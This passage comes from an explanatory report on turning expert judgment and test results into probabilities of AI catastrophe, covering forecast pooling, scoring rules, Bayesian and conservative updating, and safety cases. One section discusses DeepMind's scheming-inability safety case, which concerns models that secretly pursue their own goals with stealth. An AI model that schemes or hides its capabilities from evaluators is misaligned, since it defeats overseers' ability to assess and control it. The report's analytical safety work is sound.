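Colson and Cooke reply that this procedure is biased, and they give a good example. One expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, each expert gets half the weight, and the pooled probability of heads is 50%. If one tail is removed, the expert who favours heads gets four times the other's weight, so the pooled probability of the missing tail is only 32%. Removing a result always shifts weight away from the experts who thought it more likely, which lowers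 the pooled probability of that result.

The reply is convincing about that procedure, but Cooke is defending his own method, and the average result is weak evidence about any single panel. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions, eight experts received weight in at least one split of the questions. Seven of those eight received all of the weight in some splits and none in others. In a study of surgical procedures in San Diego, performance weights did worse than equal weights, no matter how many questions were used to set them. Performance weights did well in a study of how people respond to doses of bioterror agents, which is about the closest this evidence comes to the subject of AI risk reports.

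For AI catastrophes, the main obstacle is finding suitable test questions. They have to be close to the real question, and the experts mustn't already know the answers. Unpublished benchmark results would meet the second condition. So would the laboratory trial with novices, if the experts answered before the results came out.

Someone who can predict how novices do in a laboratory may be no good at predicting whether a terrorist group will try to start an epidemic, or whether a government will stop it. With no catastrophes to compare against, nobody can check whether the skill carries over. Ten test questions that ask for 90% ranges also can't show whether an expert's 0.1% should have been 1%. Test questions could still help with narrower estimates, such as how much a model speeds up a certain laboratory task.

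### Ten experts who read the same system card

Experts often read a model's system card, in which the developer describes the model and its test results, before giving their probabilities. If ten experts rely on the same card, and the developer's tests didn't bring out the model's full capabilities, all ten will probably underestimate the model, and averaging their probabilities won't remove the error.

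Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that dependent sources provide only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones, often very few. In the simplest case, where the experts are equally good and each pair's errors have the same correlation, the correction is the same as for repeated attempts at one task. With a correlation of 0.5, ten experts provide as much information as 1.8 independent ones, and a panel of any size provides less than two independent experts would. An eleventh expert who had read the same card would add almost nothing, while one who had tested the model independently could add a lot.

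The correlation between experts on AI panels is unknown. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) found only modest dependence between experts on panels in other fields, measured by how close their medians came to the truth. Those experts often had years of separate field experience, so people who all depend on a few developers' documents may well be more correlated. Cooke also found that agreement among experts did not predict how well the panel performed, so a narrow spread of answers is weak evidence that the answers are right.

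### Reporting the spread

A pooled value of 7.0% could come from Carl, Dora and Emil, or from three people who all said 7%. If all three said 7%, there may be little left to discuss. But if Emil's answer is 200 times Carl's, the most useful step is to find out why. Emil may know of an attack that the others haven't considered, or he may count smaller events as catastrophes.

A pooled value can also describe a view that nobody holds, as the mean did for the hardest Cybench puzzle. Averaging the ends of experts' ranges can cause the same problem. If one expert thinks a model succeeds in 0% to 1% of attempts and another thinks 10% to 11%, the averaged range is 5% to 6%, which both consider very unlikely. Cooke and colleagues call this a common and rather severe mistake. They recommend averaging the full distributions, which would still give weight to both experts' ranges.

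Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, found that errors in experts' single-number forecasts are very fat-tailed, meaning that huge errors are fairly common. Simulations in the paper showed that averages of such forecasts may never stabilize, even as more experts are added. This is a bigger problem for estimates of deaths or financial losses than for probabilities, which can't go above 100%.

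The choice of rule can decide whether a model is released. If a company had promised to delay any release with more than a 5% chance of catastrophe, it would have to delay under the example panel's mean, but not under its median or geometric mean of odds. The company should therefore choose the rule before it sees the experts' answers, and publish the individual answers with the pooled value. With three experts, this fits on one line: "0.1%, 1% and 20%; mean 7.0%, median 1%".

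## How well such probabilities have matched events

When a company's experts give probabilities of 0.1%, 1% and 20%, the company will want to know whose past estimates have been accurate. Judging this takes many questions, because one outcome proves very little. An expert who gives a catastrophe a 1% probability may have made a sound estimate even if the catastrophe happens.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 10% of the events they put at 10% will happen. Resolution is how well the forecaster separates events that happen from events that don't. If it rains on 30 days out of 100, someone who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution. A second forecaster says 60% on 40 of the days, and it rains on 24 of them. She says 10% on the other 60 days, and it rains on six of them.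 She is just as well calibrated, but her forecasts are much more useful because they help distinguish wet days from dry ones.

### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The Brier score combines the two qualities. It is the average of

(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The first rain forecaster scores 0.21 and the second 0.15. The score splits into three parts:

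Brier score = calibration error + b(1 − b) − resolution

Here b is the share of events that happened, which is 30% in the town. Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the matching frequencies. Resolution is the average squared gap between those frequencies and b. For the second forecaster, this gives 0 + 0.21 − 0.06 = 0.15.

The logarithmic score is −ln(q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and lower is again better. Under both rules, forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. The rules differ most on confident mistakes. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens scores 1 under the Brier rule and infinity under the logarithmic rule.

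| Forecast of a catastrophe | Brier, if it doesn't happen | Brier, if it does | Logarithmic, if it doesn't | Logarithmic, if it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carl, 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| Dora, 1% | 0.0001 | 0.980 | 0.010 | 4.61 |
| Emil, 20% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.223 | 1.61 |

If nothing happens, the Brier scores of Carl and Dora differ by about 0.0001, although her probability is ten times his. If two people give probabilities of 40% and 50% to an event that doesn't happen, their scores differ by 0.09, about 900 times as much. In a contest that mixes ordinary questions with rare disasters, the disasters will hardly affect the Brier ranking unless one occurs. The logarithmic score separates small probabilities better, but the gap is still small unless a disaster occurs.

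### A hundred questions at 1%

Suppose someone says 1% on each of 100 independent questions, and is right to.

| Events that happen | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| One | 37% |
| Two | 18% |
| Three or more | 8% |

A perfect forecaster has an 8% chance of seeing at least three times as many events as expected, and so of looking badly overconfident. A run of no events is just as hard to interpret. It has a 37% chance of happening if the true probability is 1% and a 90% chance if the true probability is 0.1%, so it favours the lower figure by a factor of only about 2.5.

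Rejecting a forecast probability of 1% at the usual 95% confidence level would take 299 independent questions on which the event never happened, just as rejecting a 1% failure rate takes 299 trials without a failure. Evaluators can run 299 trials in an afternoon, but hardly anyone has answered 299 questions about AI disasters. Those questions also wouldn't be independent, because one burst of AI progress could settle dozens of them.

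### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle flew often enough to test two very different credences. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated Challenger's breakup in January 1986. In his appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986), he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a vehicle and its crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher figures came from working engineers and the lower ones from managers.

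NASA lost Challenger on the 25th flight and Columbia on the 113th, and retired the Shuttle after 135.

| | If the risk is 1 in 100,000 per flight | If the risk is 1 in 100 per flight |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of no loss in the first 24 flights | 99.98% | 79% |
| Expected losses in 135 flights | 0.001 | 1.35 |
| Chance of two or more losses in 135 flights | about 1 in 1.1 million | 39% |

Before Challenger, the sampled rate was 0 losses in 24 flights, which was consistent with both the engineers' and the managers' estimates. The final rate was 2 losses in 135 flights, or about 1.5%, with an exact 95% confidence interval from about 0.2% to 5%. The engineers' estimate falls within that interval, while the managers' estimate is less than a hundredth of its lower bound.

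The higher figure was also based on a count of failures. Feynman describes a range safety officer who started from nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, of which 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. The officer then lowered the figure to allow for the extra care NASA took, and thought that 1 in 100 might be achievable. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no crew and that a crewed vehicle must be far more reliable, but that requirement was not evidence of the Shuttle's actual reliability.

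A single case is limited evidence. NASA redesigned parts of the Shuttle after Challenger, so the 135 flights did not all carry the same risk. People also retell this story because the managers were so wrong, and very low estimates that held up get little attention.

### Forecasts of AI progress since 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Experts and superforecasters also finished this tournament far apart on AI. The median expert put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% and the median superforecaster at 0.38%, according to the Longterm Wiki, a partly machine-written reference site.

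Nobody can score those answers yet, but 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group assigned to four AI results that later occurred.

| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
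| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Events that a calibrated forecaster puts at 9% happen about one time in 11, so a single row would be weak evidence of poor calibration. Four surprises in the same direction are harder to attribute to chance, but they count for less than four independent misses because they probably had a common cause, that AI in general improved faster than people expected.

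Across all the resolved questions, the specialists and the superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, and the specialists were further off. Their median forecast was that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters' was 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still did not beat the algorithm that extended the trend.

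Later forecasts have also underestimated progress. Epoch AI, a research group, scored predictions about AI in 2025 and found one clear failure, a median forecast that was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles in Murray and colleagues' pilot. Some respondents had thought that companies would avoid reporting high scores because they would attract scrutiny. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had also underestimated it, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

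### People and machines as forecasters in 2026

Organisations can now also ask an AI model for a probability. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments called FutureEval in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions. Typical questions from spring 2026 were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares by mid-March.

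The teams' head-to-head score is a relative form of the logarithmic score. On a yes-or-no question it is

100 × ln(bots' probability of what happened ÷ Pros' probability of what happened)

so a negative number means that the Pros did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the averages by season.

| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
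| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave about 18% less probability than the Pros to what happened, and −0.26 means about 0.3% less. The summer gap is too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935). Four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot. Adding more bots made the team worse, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08. This suggests that pooling a large panel without checking how good its members are can make its forecasts worse.

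In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result from its own benchmark. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* counters that AI models have not equalled superforecasters in the company's work for clients. Good Judgment concedes that its sample is small, and it has a commercial interest in the question. It also cites Metaculus as reporting that the Pros led every contest by a large margin, which was no longer true in 2026.

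These scores compare the teams with each other, so a tie does not show that either is well calibrated. The questions also resolve within months, and few concern anything like a catastrophe.

### How much faster people feel and how much faster they are

Experts can misjudge the effect of AI even on work they have just done themselves. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial at METR with 16 open-source developers. The developers supplied 246 real tasks from projects they knew well, and for nearly every task a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI tools.

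| Estimate | Change in time per task when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The interval around the measured figure runs from +2% to +39%, so the slowdown may have been slight, but even the lower end is far from the predictions. Those predictions were estimates of an amount, not credences, so a developer who expected to save 24% may still have thought a slowdown quite possible. The trial's headline figures would not show this.

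People sometimes underestimate how much AI speeds up their work. In an earlier experiment by Peng and colleagues, cited by Becker and colleagues, developers built a very basic web server 56% faster with AI. They had estimated a gain of only about 35%, according to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026). However, *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of studies on AI coding assistants, found that perceived gains were positive more often than objectively measured gains were.

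The 19% figure applies to tools from early 2025, and METR has had trouble updating it. In a follow-up by METR (2026), ten of the original developers took 18% less time with AI (interval −38% to +9%), and 47 new ones took 4% less (−15% to +9%). METR thinks the real gain was probably larger. Many developers now refuse to do half their work without AI, even for pay, so the keenest users stayed out of the study. Between 30% and 50% of participants also withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20 hours alone.

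METR has also tried cheaper methods. In an analysis of transcripts (METR, 2026), METR used a language model to estimate how long 5,305 pieces of AI-assisted work by seven of its staff would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold, and the analyst regards them as a soft upper limit on the real benefit.

METR (2026) then surveyed 349 technical workers about how much AI had changed their output. The median answer was a threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4-fold to 2-fold gain in the value of their work, depending on the wording. The two can differ because people use AI for quick jobs they would otherwise have skipped. For March 2025, the median respondent recalled a 1.3-fold gain in value. METR's trial found a slowdown in that period, but it studied different people and measured time rather than value.

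METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They may have corrected for the trial's result, or overcorrected. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so the sample may be unrepresentative. METR (2026) judged a staff survey in an Anthropic risk report to be weak evidence about overall risk, partly because it is difficult to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

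### Forecasts of AI-driven research that were too low

In 2026, several forecasters concluded that their forecasts of AI's effect on research had been too low. If people overrate how much AI helps them, one might expect such forecasts to be too high.

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. Early in 2026, the group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* put progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace and judged AI's contribution to research to be behind schedule. Later that year, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before.

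In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use METR's estimate to infer that AI itself was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, which would be five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November 2026 below 4%.

The old forecast seems to have missed badly, but the outcome is much less certain than an Olympiad medal. METR would not be surprised if overall progress had sped up by only 1.3-fold, in which case AI's share would be well below 1.7 and the forecast would look fine. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

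Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, likewise thinks that progress has been faster than most outside researchers projected. She estimates that doubling overall progress would require Anthropic's researchers to work about ten times as fast. They would need to find better methods perhaps two to three times as fast. Experiments also need computing power, which AI does not multiply, so in her simple model the gain in labour has to be the square of that, or four to nine times. She raises this to about ten because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic staff informally report working about 12 times as fast.

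The match is weak support for either number, because Cotra calls her own figure very uncertain, and METR's trial and survey give good reason to distrust the staff's figure.

Ten months before her January forecasts for software engineering in 2026 were due, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that they felt much too conservative. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a similar change, from expecting progress in 2026 to be a bit slower than in 2025 to expecting it to be decidedly faster.

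By contrast, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) argues that forecasts greatly overstate how long a task AI can complete in real research. It cites data from inside OpenAI, where the length of real tasks that AI could do with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or extrapolations from METR's benchmark implied. Forecasts could be too low for benchmarks and too high for real research, because benchmarks mostly contain tasks that a computer can grade, and AI may be improving faster on those than on messier work.

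### From short-run questions to rare catastrophes

Arguably, people with a good record on ordinary questions deserve more trust about catastrophes. The same habits help with both, such as starting from how often similar things have happened and not overreacting to news. Good Judgment cites an interest-rate decision on which superforecasters hardly changed their forecast when others did, and were right. The tournament also shows that such questions measure skill, since a sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

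The direct evidence is less encouraging. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of various risks by 2100 and found correlations close to zero. The most accurate forecasters were about as worried as the others, so their record gives no reason to prefer either 3% or 0.38%. Short-run skill may still carry over to long-run estimates. With only 38 resolved questions, luck must have blurred the differences between participants, and a real link could be hard to see.

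Accuracy may depend as much on the kind of question as on the time horizon. Risk panels often ask conditional questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier. Nobody yet knows how far their success on ordinary questions extends to other kinds.

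The more accurate group also varies with the question. Specialists came closer on AI benchmarks, but superforecasters came closer on the laboratory trial with novices, whose success the virologists had greatly overestimated. By contrast, the biological-risk panel expected a model to reach a given score on a virology test years later than one did. A catastrophe caused by misuse requires both a capable model and people able to do harm with it. A forecaster who underestimates the model and overestimates the people could give a reasonable probability by luck because the errors offset each other, and a good record on one kind of question would not reveal the error on the other.

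More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and specialists at 9%. The result will favour the specialists by a factor of nine if he does, but the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.09 if he doesn't.

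## Updating an expert probability on test results

Experts often state a probability that a model has a dangerous capability before evaluators have tested the model. When the results arrive, Bayes' rule gives the probability they should move to. The calculation uses the expert's earlier probability, called the prior, and how likely the test result was if the model has the capability and if it lacks it.

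Suppose Dora starts with a credence of 20% that a new model can write a working exploit for a certain industrial controller. Evaluators then run a test that detects this capability in 70% of the models that have it, and never in a model that lacks it. The result is clean, meaning that they find no sign of the capability. Dora's new credence should be

P(capable | clean) = P(clean | capable) × P(capable) ÷ P(clean)

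= (0.3 × 0.2) ÷ (0.3 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.8) = 0.06 ÷ 0.86 ≈ 7%

Someone who started at 60% would come down only to 31%, so the two would still disagree after seeing the same result.

Tutoring software often works in a similar way. *Position* (2025) describes programs that treat each skill as something a pupil has or lacks and revise the probability that the pupil has it after every answer. A software company can study thousands of pupils to learn how often someone with a skill still gets a question wrong. AI evaluators rarely have even a few models that they know have a dangerous capability, so a figure like the 70% in Dora's calculation is usually a credence too.

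### Shared flaws and independent tests

Suppose the evaluators run five such tests and none detects the capability. If the tests are independent, the probability that all five would miss the capability in a model that has it is 0.3^5, or about 0.24%, and Dora's credence falls to 0.06%. Independence here means that if the model has the capability, a miss on one test doesn't make a miss on the next more likely.

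But perhaps all five tests run the model in the same software, which cuts off its answers before it can finish an exploit. If that flaw explains every miss, Dora learns nothing more from the other four tests after the first clean result, and her credence stays at about 7%. The two answers differ by a factor of more than 100, although both are based on five tests.

Most real cases fall in between. The table assumes that each test still misses a capable model 30% of the time, but that some of those misses come from a flaw that would hide the capability from every test, while the rest are independent.

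| Chance of a flaw that hides the capability from every test | Dora's credence after 1 clean test | After 5 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.0% | 0.06% | about 1 in 100 billion |
| 5% | 7.0% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 7.0% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 30% | 7.0% | 7.0% | 7.0% |

If there is a 5% chance that the tests share a flaw, Dora's credence after five clean results is about 20 times as high as it would be if the tests were independent. Fifteen more clean results from the same kind of test would lower it only from 1.3% to 1.2%. One clean result from a test that doesn't share the flaw, with the same 70% detection rate, would lower it to about 0.4%. Evaluators with money for one more test should therefore usually use a different method.

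The same problem arises in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In its 2025 safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind argued that a model would need both great stealth and an understanding of its own situation to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals, and that this model lacks at least one of them. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which builds a larger case on DeepMind's, lists among its doubts that two claims about what the model can't do rest on the same method of testing with stand-in tasks. If that method understates ability, both claims could be wrong at once.

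### Updating a rate

The exploit test with 0 successes in 300 attempts can also inform a credence about how often the model succeeds. Analysts usually describe that credence with a beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b. It behaves like a record of a successes and b failures from before the test. After k successes in n independent attempts, the new distribution has parameters a + k and b + n − k, and its mean is

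(a + k) ÷ (a + b + n)

This mean is also the person's probability that the next attempt will succeed. A uniform prior (a = b = 1) treats every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. The Jeffreys prior (a = b = 0.5) puts more weight on rates near 0% and 100%. The last column of the table gives results for someone whose earlier experience is equivalent to 1 success and 999 failures.

| Test result | Mean with uniform prior | Mean with Jeffreys prior | Mean with a = 1, b = 999 |
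|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 300 | 0.33% | 0.17% | 0.08% |
| 0 of 30,000 | 0.0033% | 0.0017% | 0.0032% |
| 3 of 300 | 1.3% | 1.2% | 0.31% |
| 30 of 300 | 10.3% | 10.1% | 2.4% |

The prior has little effect when successes far outnumber a and attempts far outnumber a + b. With 30 successes in 300 attempts, the uniform and Jeffreys priors give nearly the same estimate, but the third prior still lowers it substantially because it has as much weight as 1,000 attempts. With no successes, the choice of a matters however many attempts are made. The uniform estimate is twice the Jeffreys estimate after 300 attempts and after 30,000.

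The choice of prior matters even more over many attempts. After 300 failed attempts, the uniform prior implies a 97% chance of at least one success in the next 10,000, and the Jeffreys prior implies an 83% chance. Ana put the chance at only about 5% after the same 300 failures, because most of her credence was on a rate of exactly zero, and both of these priors give that rate no probability. A prior that looks neutral can therefore imply near-certainty that an attacker who keeps trying will succeed.

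Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn that writing down a complete prior forces people to add assumptions they can't justify. These assumptions may do no harm when data are plentiful, but they are dangerous when a test has recorded few or no failures.

One response is to use a set of priors and report the range of answers. For 0 of 300, the three priors in the table give 0.08% to 0.33%. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies a set of priors to AI models. Its method also weights each type of task by how often users bring it to the model, and predicts the chance that the model will get through a run of future tasks without a failure. The method assumes that every task starts in a fresh session, so it doesn't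 suit agents whose later steps depend on earlier ones. Many hacking evaluations use such agents.

### Doubt about the argument itself

Dora's calculation is only as good as its assumptions. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk report really gives the probability of a catastrophe on the condition that its own argument is sound. A reader who wants the probability itself needs

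P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound.

Suppose that a report's argument, if sound, implies a 0.01% chance of catastrophe. Dora is 95% confident that it is sound, and thinks the chance would be 2% otherwise. Her total is

0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.000095 + 0.001 ≈ 0.11%

That is 11 times the report's figure, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from the 5% doubt.

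Ord and colleagues estimate how likely an argument is to be sound by dividing it into a background theory, a model that applies the theory to the case, and the calculations. For an AI report, the theory might be that an attacker can't do serious damage without a certain skill. The model would be that the test tasks represent that skill, and the calculations would include the count and its upper bound. If Dora is 99% confident in the theory, 97% in the model given the theory, and 99% in the calculations, she is about 95% confident that the argument is sound, as in the example.

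The theory can be wrong even when the test results are counted correctly. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six outside reviewers found two counterexamples in business history to the premise that a model needs top human-level stealth to cause severe harm. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024, and a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012 caused 45 minutes of unintended orders that lost more than $460 million. Neither incident involved stealth, and no number of clean stealth tests would have revealed this weakness in the argument.

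A 5% chance of a serious flaw does not seem too pessimistic for an argument about AI risk, given the error rates in fields with older methods. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny given to papers in the top journals. They regard this as a lower limit on the rate of serious flaws, because many flawed papers never warrant retraction. They also calculate that hospitals get the dose wrong in about 1% to 2% of drug administrations, even though lives depend on it.

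Doubt about an argument can raise or lower a moderate probability, as Ord and colleagues acknowledge, because a flawed argument could have understated or overstated the risk. But when an argument implies an extremely low probability, almost any alternative is higher, so doubt tends to raise the estimate. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) cites a physicist, Michelangelo Mangano, who spoke of a probability below 10^-40 for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that the argument is wrong, and a one-in-a-million chance of disaster in that case, the total is about 10^-12, which is 10^28 times larger than 10^-40.

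Another objection is that no argument can remove the doubt, because the new argument might be flawed too. Ord and colleagues reply that a second, independent argument still reduces the doubt. If Dora had two independent arguments for the 0.01% figure, each with a 5% chance of being unsound, the chance that both were unsound would be only 0.25%. Her total would fall from 0.11% to about 0.015%. As with tests, this works only if the arguments don't share a flaw.

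### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers who assess safety-critical software often have strong reasons for one or two beliefs about it but not for a complete prior. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes how this caused trouble at Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor. The original requirement was that its main protection software should fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands. Experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence, and the regulators eventually accepted 1 in 1,000. Part of the reasoning seemed to be that anyone reasonably confident of the 1 in 10,000 claim could safely treat the 1 in 1,000 claim as true.

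Bishop and colleagues tested that reasoning with a method now called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, and the method uses the prior consistent with those beliefs that gives the most pessimistic estimate of failure. Before any testing, an expert would need 99.91% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000 to treat 1 in 1,000 as a safe figure for the probability of failure on the next demand.

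The method becomes more useful once there are test results. Suppose that before the exploit test, Ana will commit to only one belief, a 90% credence that the model's success rate is at most 1 in 2,000 per attempt.

1. Before the test, the worst prior that fits puts 90% on a rate of exactly 1 in 2,000 and the other 10% on a rate of 100%. The probability that the next attempt succeeds is then 0.9 × 0.0005 + 0.1 × 1, or about 10%.
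2. The model fails all 300 attempts, which rules out a rate of 100%. The worst place for the other 10% is now a rate low enough to make 300 failures believable but high enough to be dangerous. This turns out to be about 1 in 250.
3. Bayes' rule reweights the two rates. A model with the lower rate would fail 300 times running about 86% of the time, and one with the higher rate about 30% of the time. Ana's credence becomes 96.2% for the lower rate and 3.8% for the higher.
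4. The probability that the next attempt succeeds is 0.962 × 0.0005 + 0.038 × 0.00395, or about 0.063%, which is 1 in 1,600.

If the attempts are independent, no prior that fits Ana's one belief can give a higher answer. The figure is well below the uniform prior's 0.33% because she held a strong belief before the test. Under a uniform prior, the credence in a rate that low is only 0.05%.

More failures would bring her figure closer to 1 in 2,000 but never below it, because she has made no claim about lower rates. If she also states, as part of her 90%, a 50% credence that the model can't do the task at all, the figure drops to about 1 in 3,000 and keeps falling as failures add up. Bishop and colleagues think experts would find such a belief easier to support than a claim about tiny rates, since they might have proofs or a very simple design to cite. Experts have little evidence of either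 kind for AI models.

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to self-driving cars. A classical test requires 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that a car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers do. An assessor with a 90% prior credence that the car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver needs only 69 million. At a prior credence of 10%, the requirement rises to 476 million. The conservative method therefore doesn't always require more testing than the classical one, but an assessor who uses it to test less has to defend the 90% prior credence.

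The worst prior depends on the question, so Ana couldn't safely use her 1 in 1,600 to calculate the chance of a success in 10,000 attempts. She would have to find the worst prior for that question. Zhao and colleagues warn that reusing a prior from a different question makes estimates too optimistic.

Conservative assumptions about a prior can greatly increase the amount of testing required. In an example from Salako and Muhammad's *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), an assessor wants 99% confidence that software will handle its next 46 demands. With a uniform prior, the assessor needs to see 4,602 demands without a failure. If the assessor keeps only three facts about that prior and assumes the worst about the rest, the number rises to 46,861. Salako and Muhammad also note that small departures from independence between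 trials can change the results significantly.

AI companies often want to use tests of an earlier model as evidence about a new one. A similar question arises when a self-driving car moves to a new environment. In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), an assessor with 200 failure-free tests in the new environment is 84.4% confident that the failure rate is acceptable. Adding 1,000 failure-free tests from the old environment raises that confidence to about 89.9%. It levels off there, however many old tests are added, because it is limited by the assessor's starting beliefs, including a 90% credence that the new environment is no worse than the old one.

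The same mathematics favours gradual release. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) gives the example of assessors who are 80% confident that a system's accident rate is at most 1 in 100,000 per use. They would need about 1,000 uses without an accident to justify even a bound of 1 in 10,000. A stricter claim, held with the same 80% confidence, would hardly change the bound in early use, because nearly all of the bound comes from the chance that the claim is wrong. If an AI model could cause a catastrophe, though, its first accident may be the catastrophe that gradual release was meant to avoid.

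### Confidence levels for AI safety cases

A safety case usually ends in a yes-or-no claim, for example that releasing a model "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to put a probability on such a claim using Assurance 2.0, a method that first checks the argument's logic and then combines the confidence in its parts.

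They worked through one fragment of a published template, whose claim is that a company could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. This depends on detecting the attack within one day, updating the safety case within five more, and switching the model off within another one. It also depends on four linking assumptions, including that these steps together are enough.

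There are two simple ways to combine the seven parts. Multiplying their probabilities is correct if the parts are independent. Subtracting the total of the doubts (100% minus each probability) from 100% gives a lower limit that holds even if they aren't. As an illustration, Barrett and colleagues gave the three steps probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80%. After including their figures for the linking assumptions, multiplication gave a confidence of about 20%, and the second method gave a lower limit of zero.

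To reach 95% for the whole fragment, each part would need about 99.3% under either method. Barrett and colleagues expect this to be extremely difficult, and the fragment is a small piece of a much larger case. If each part reached only 97%, multiplying them would give about 81% for the fragment. Using 81% instead of 95% in Dora's example would raise her probability of catastrophe from 0.11% to about 0.39%.

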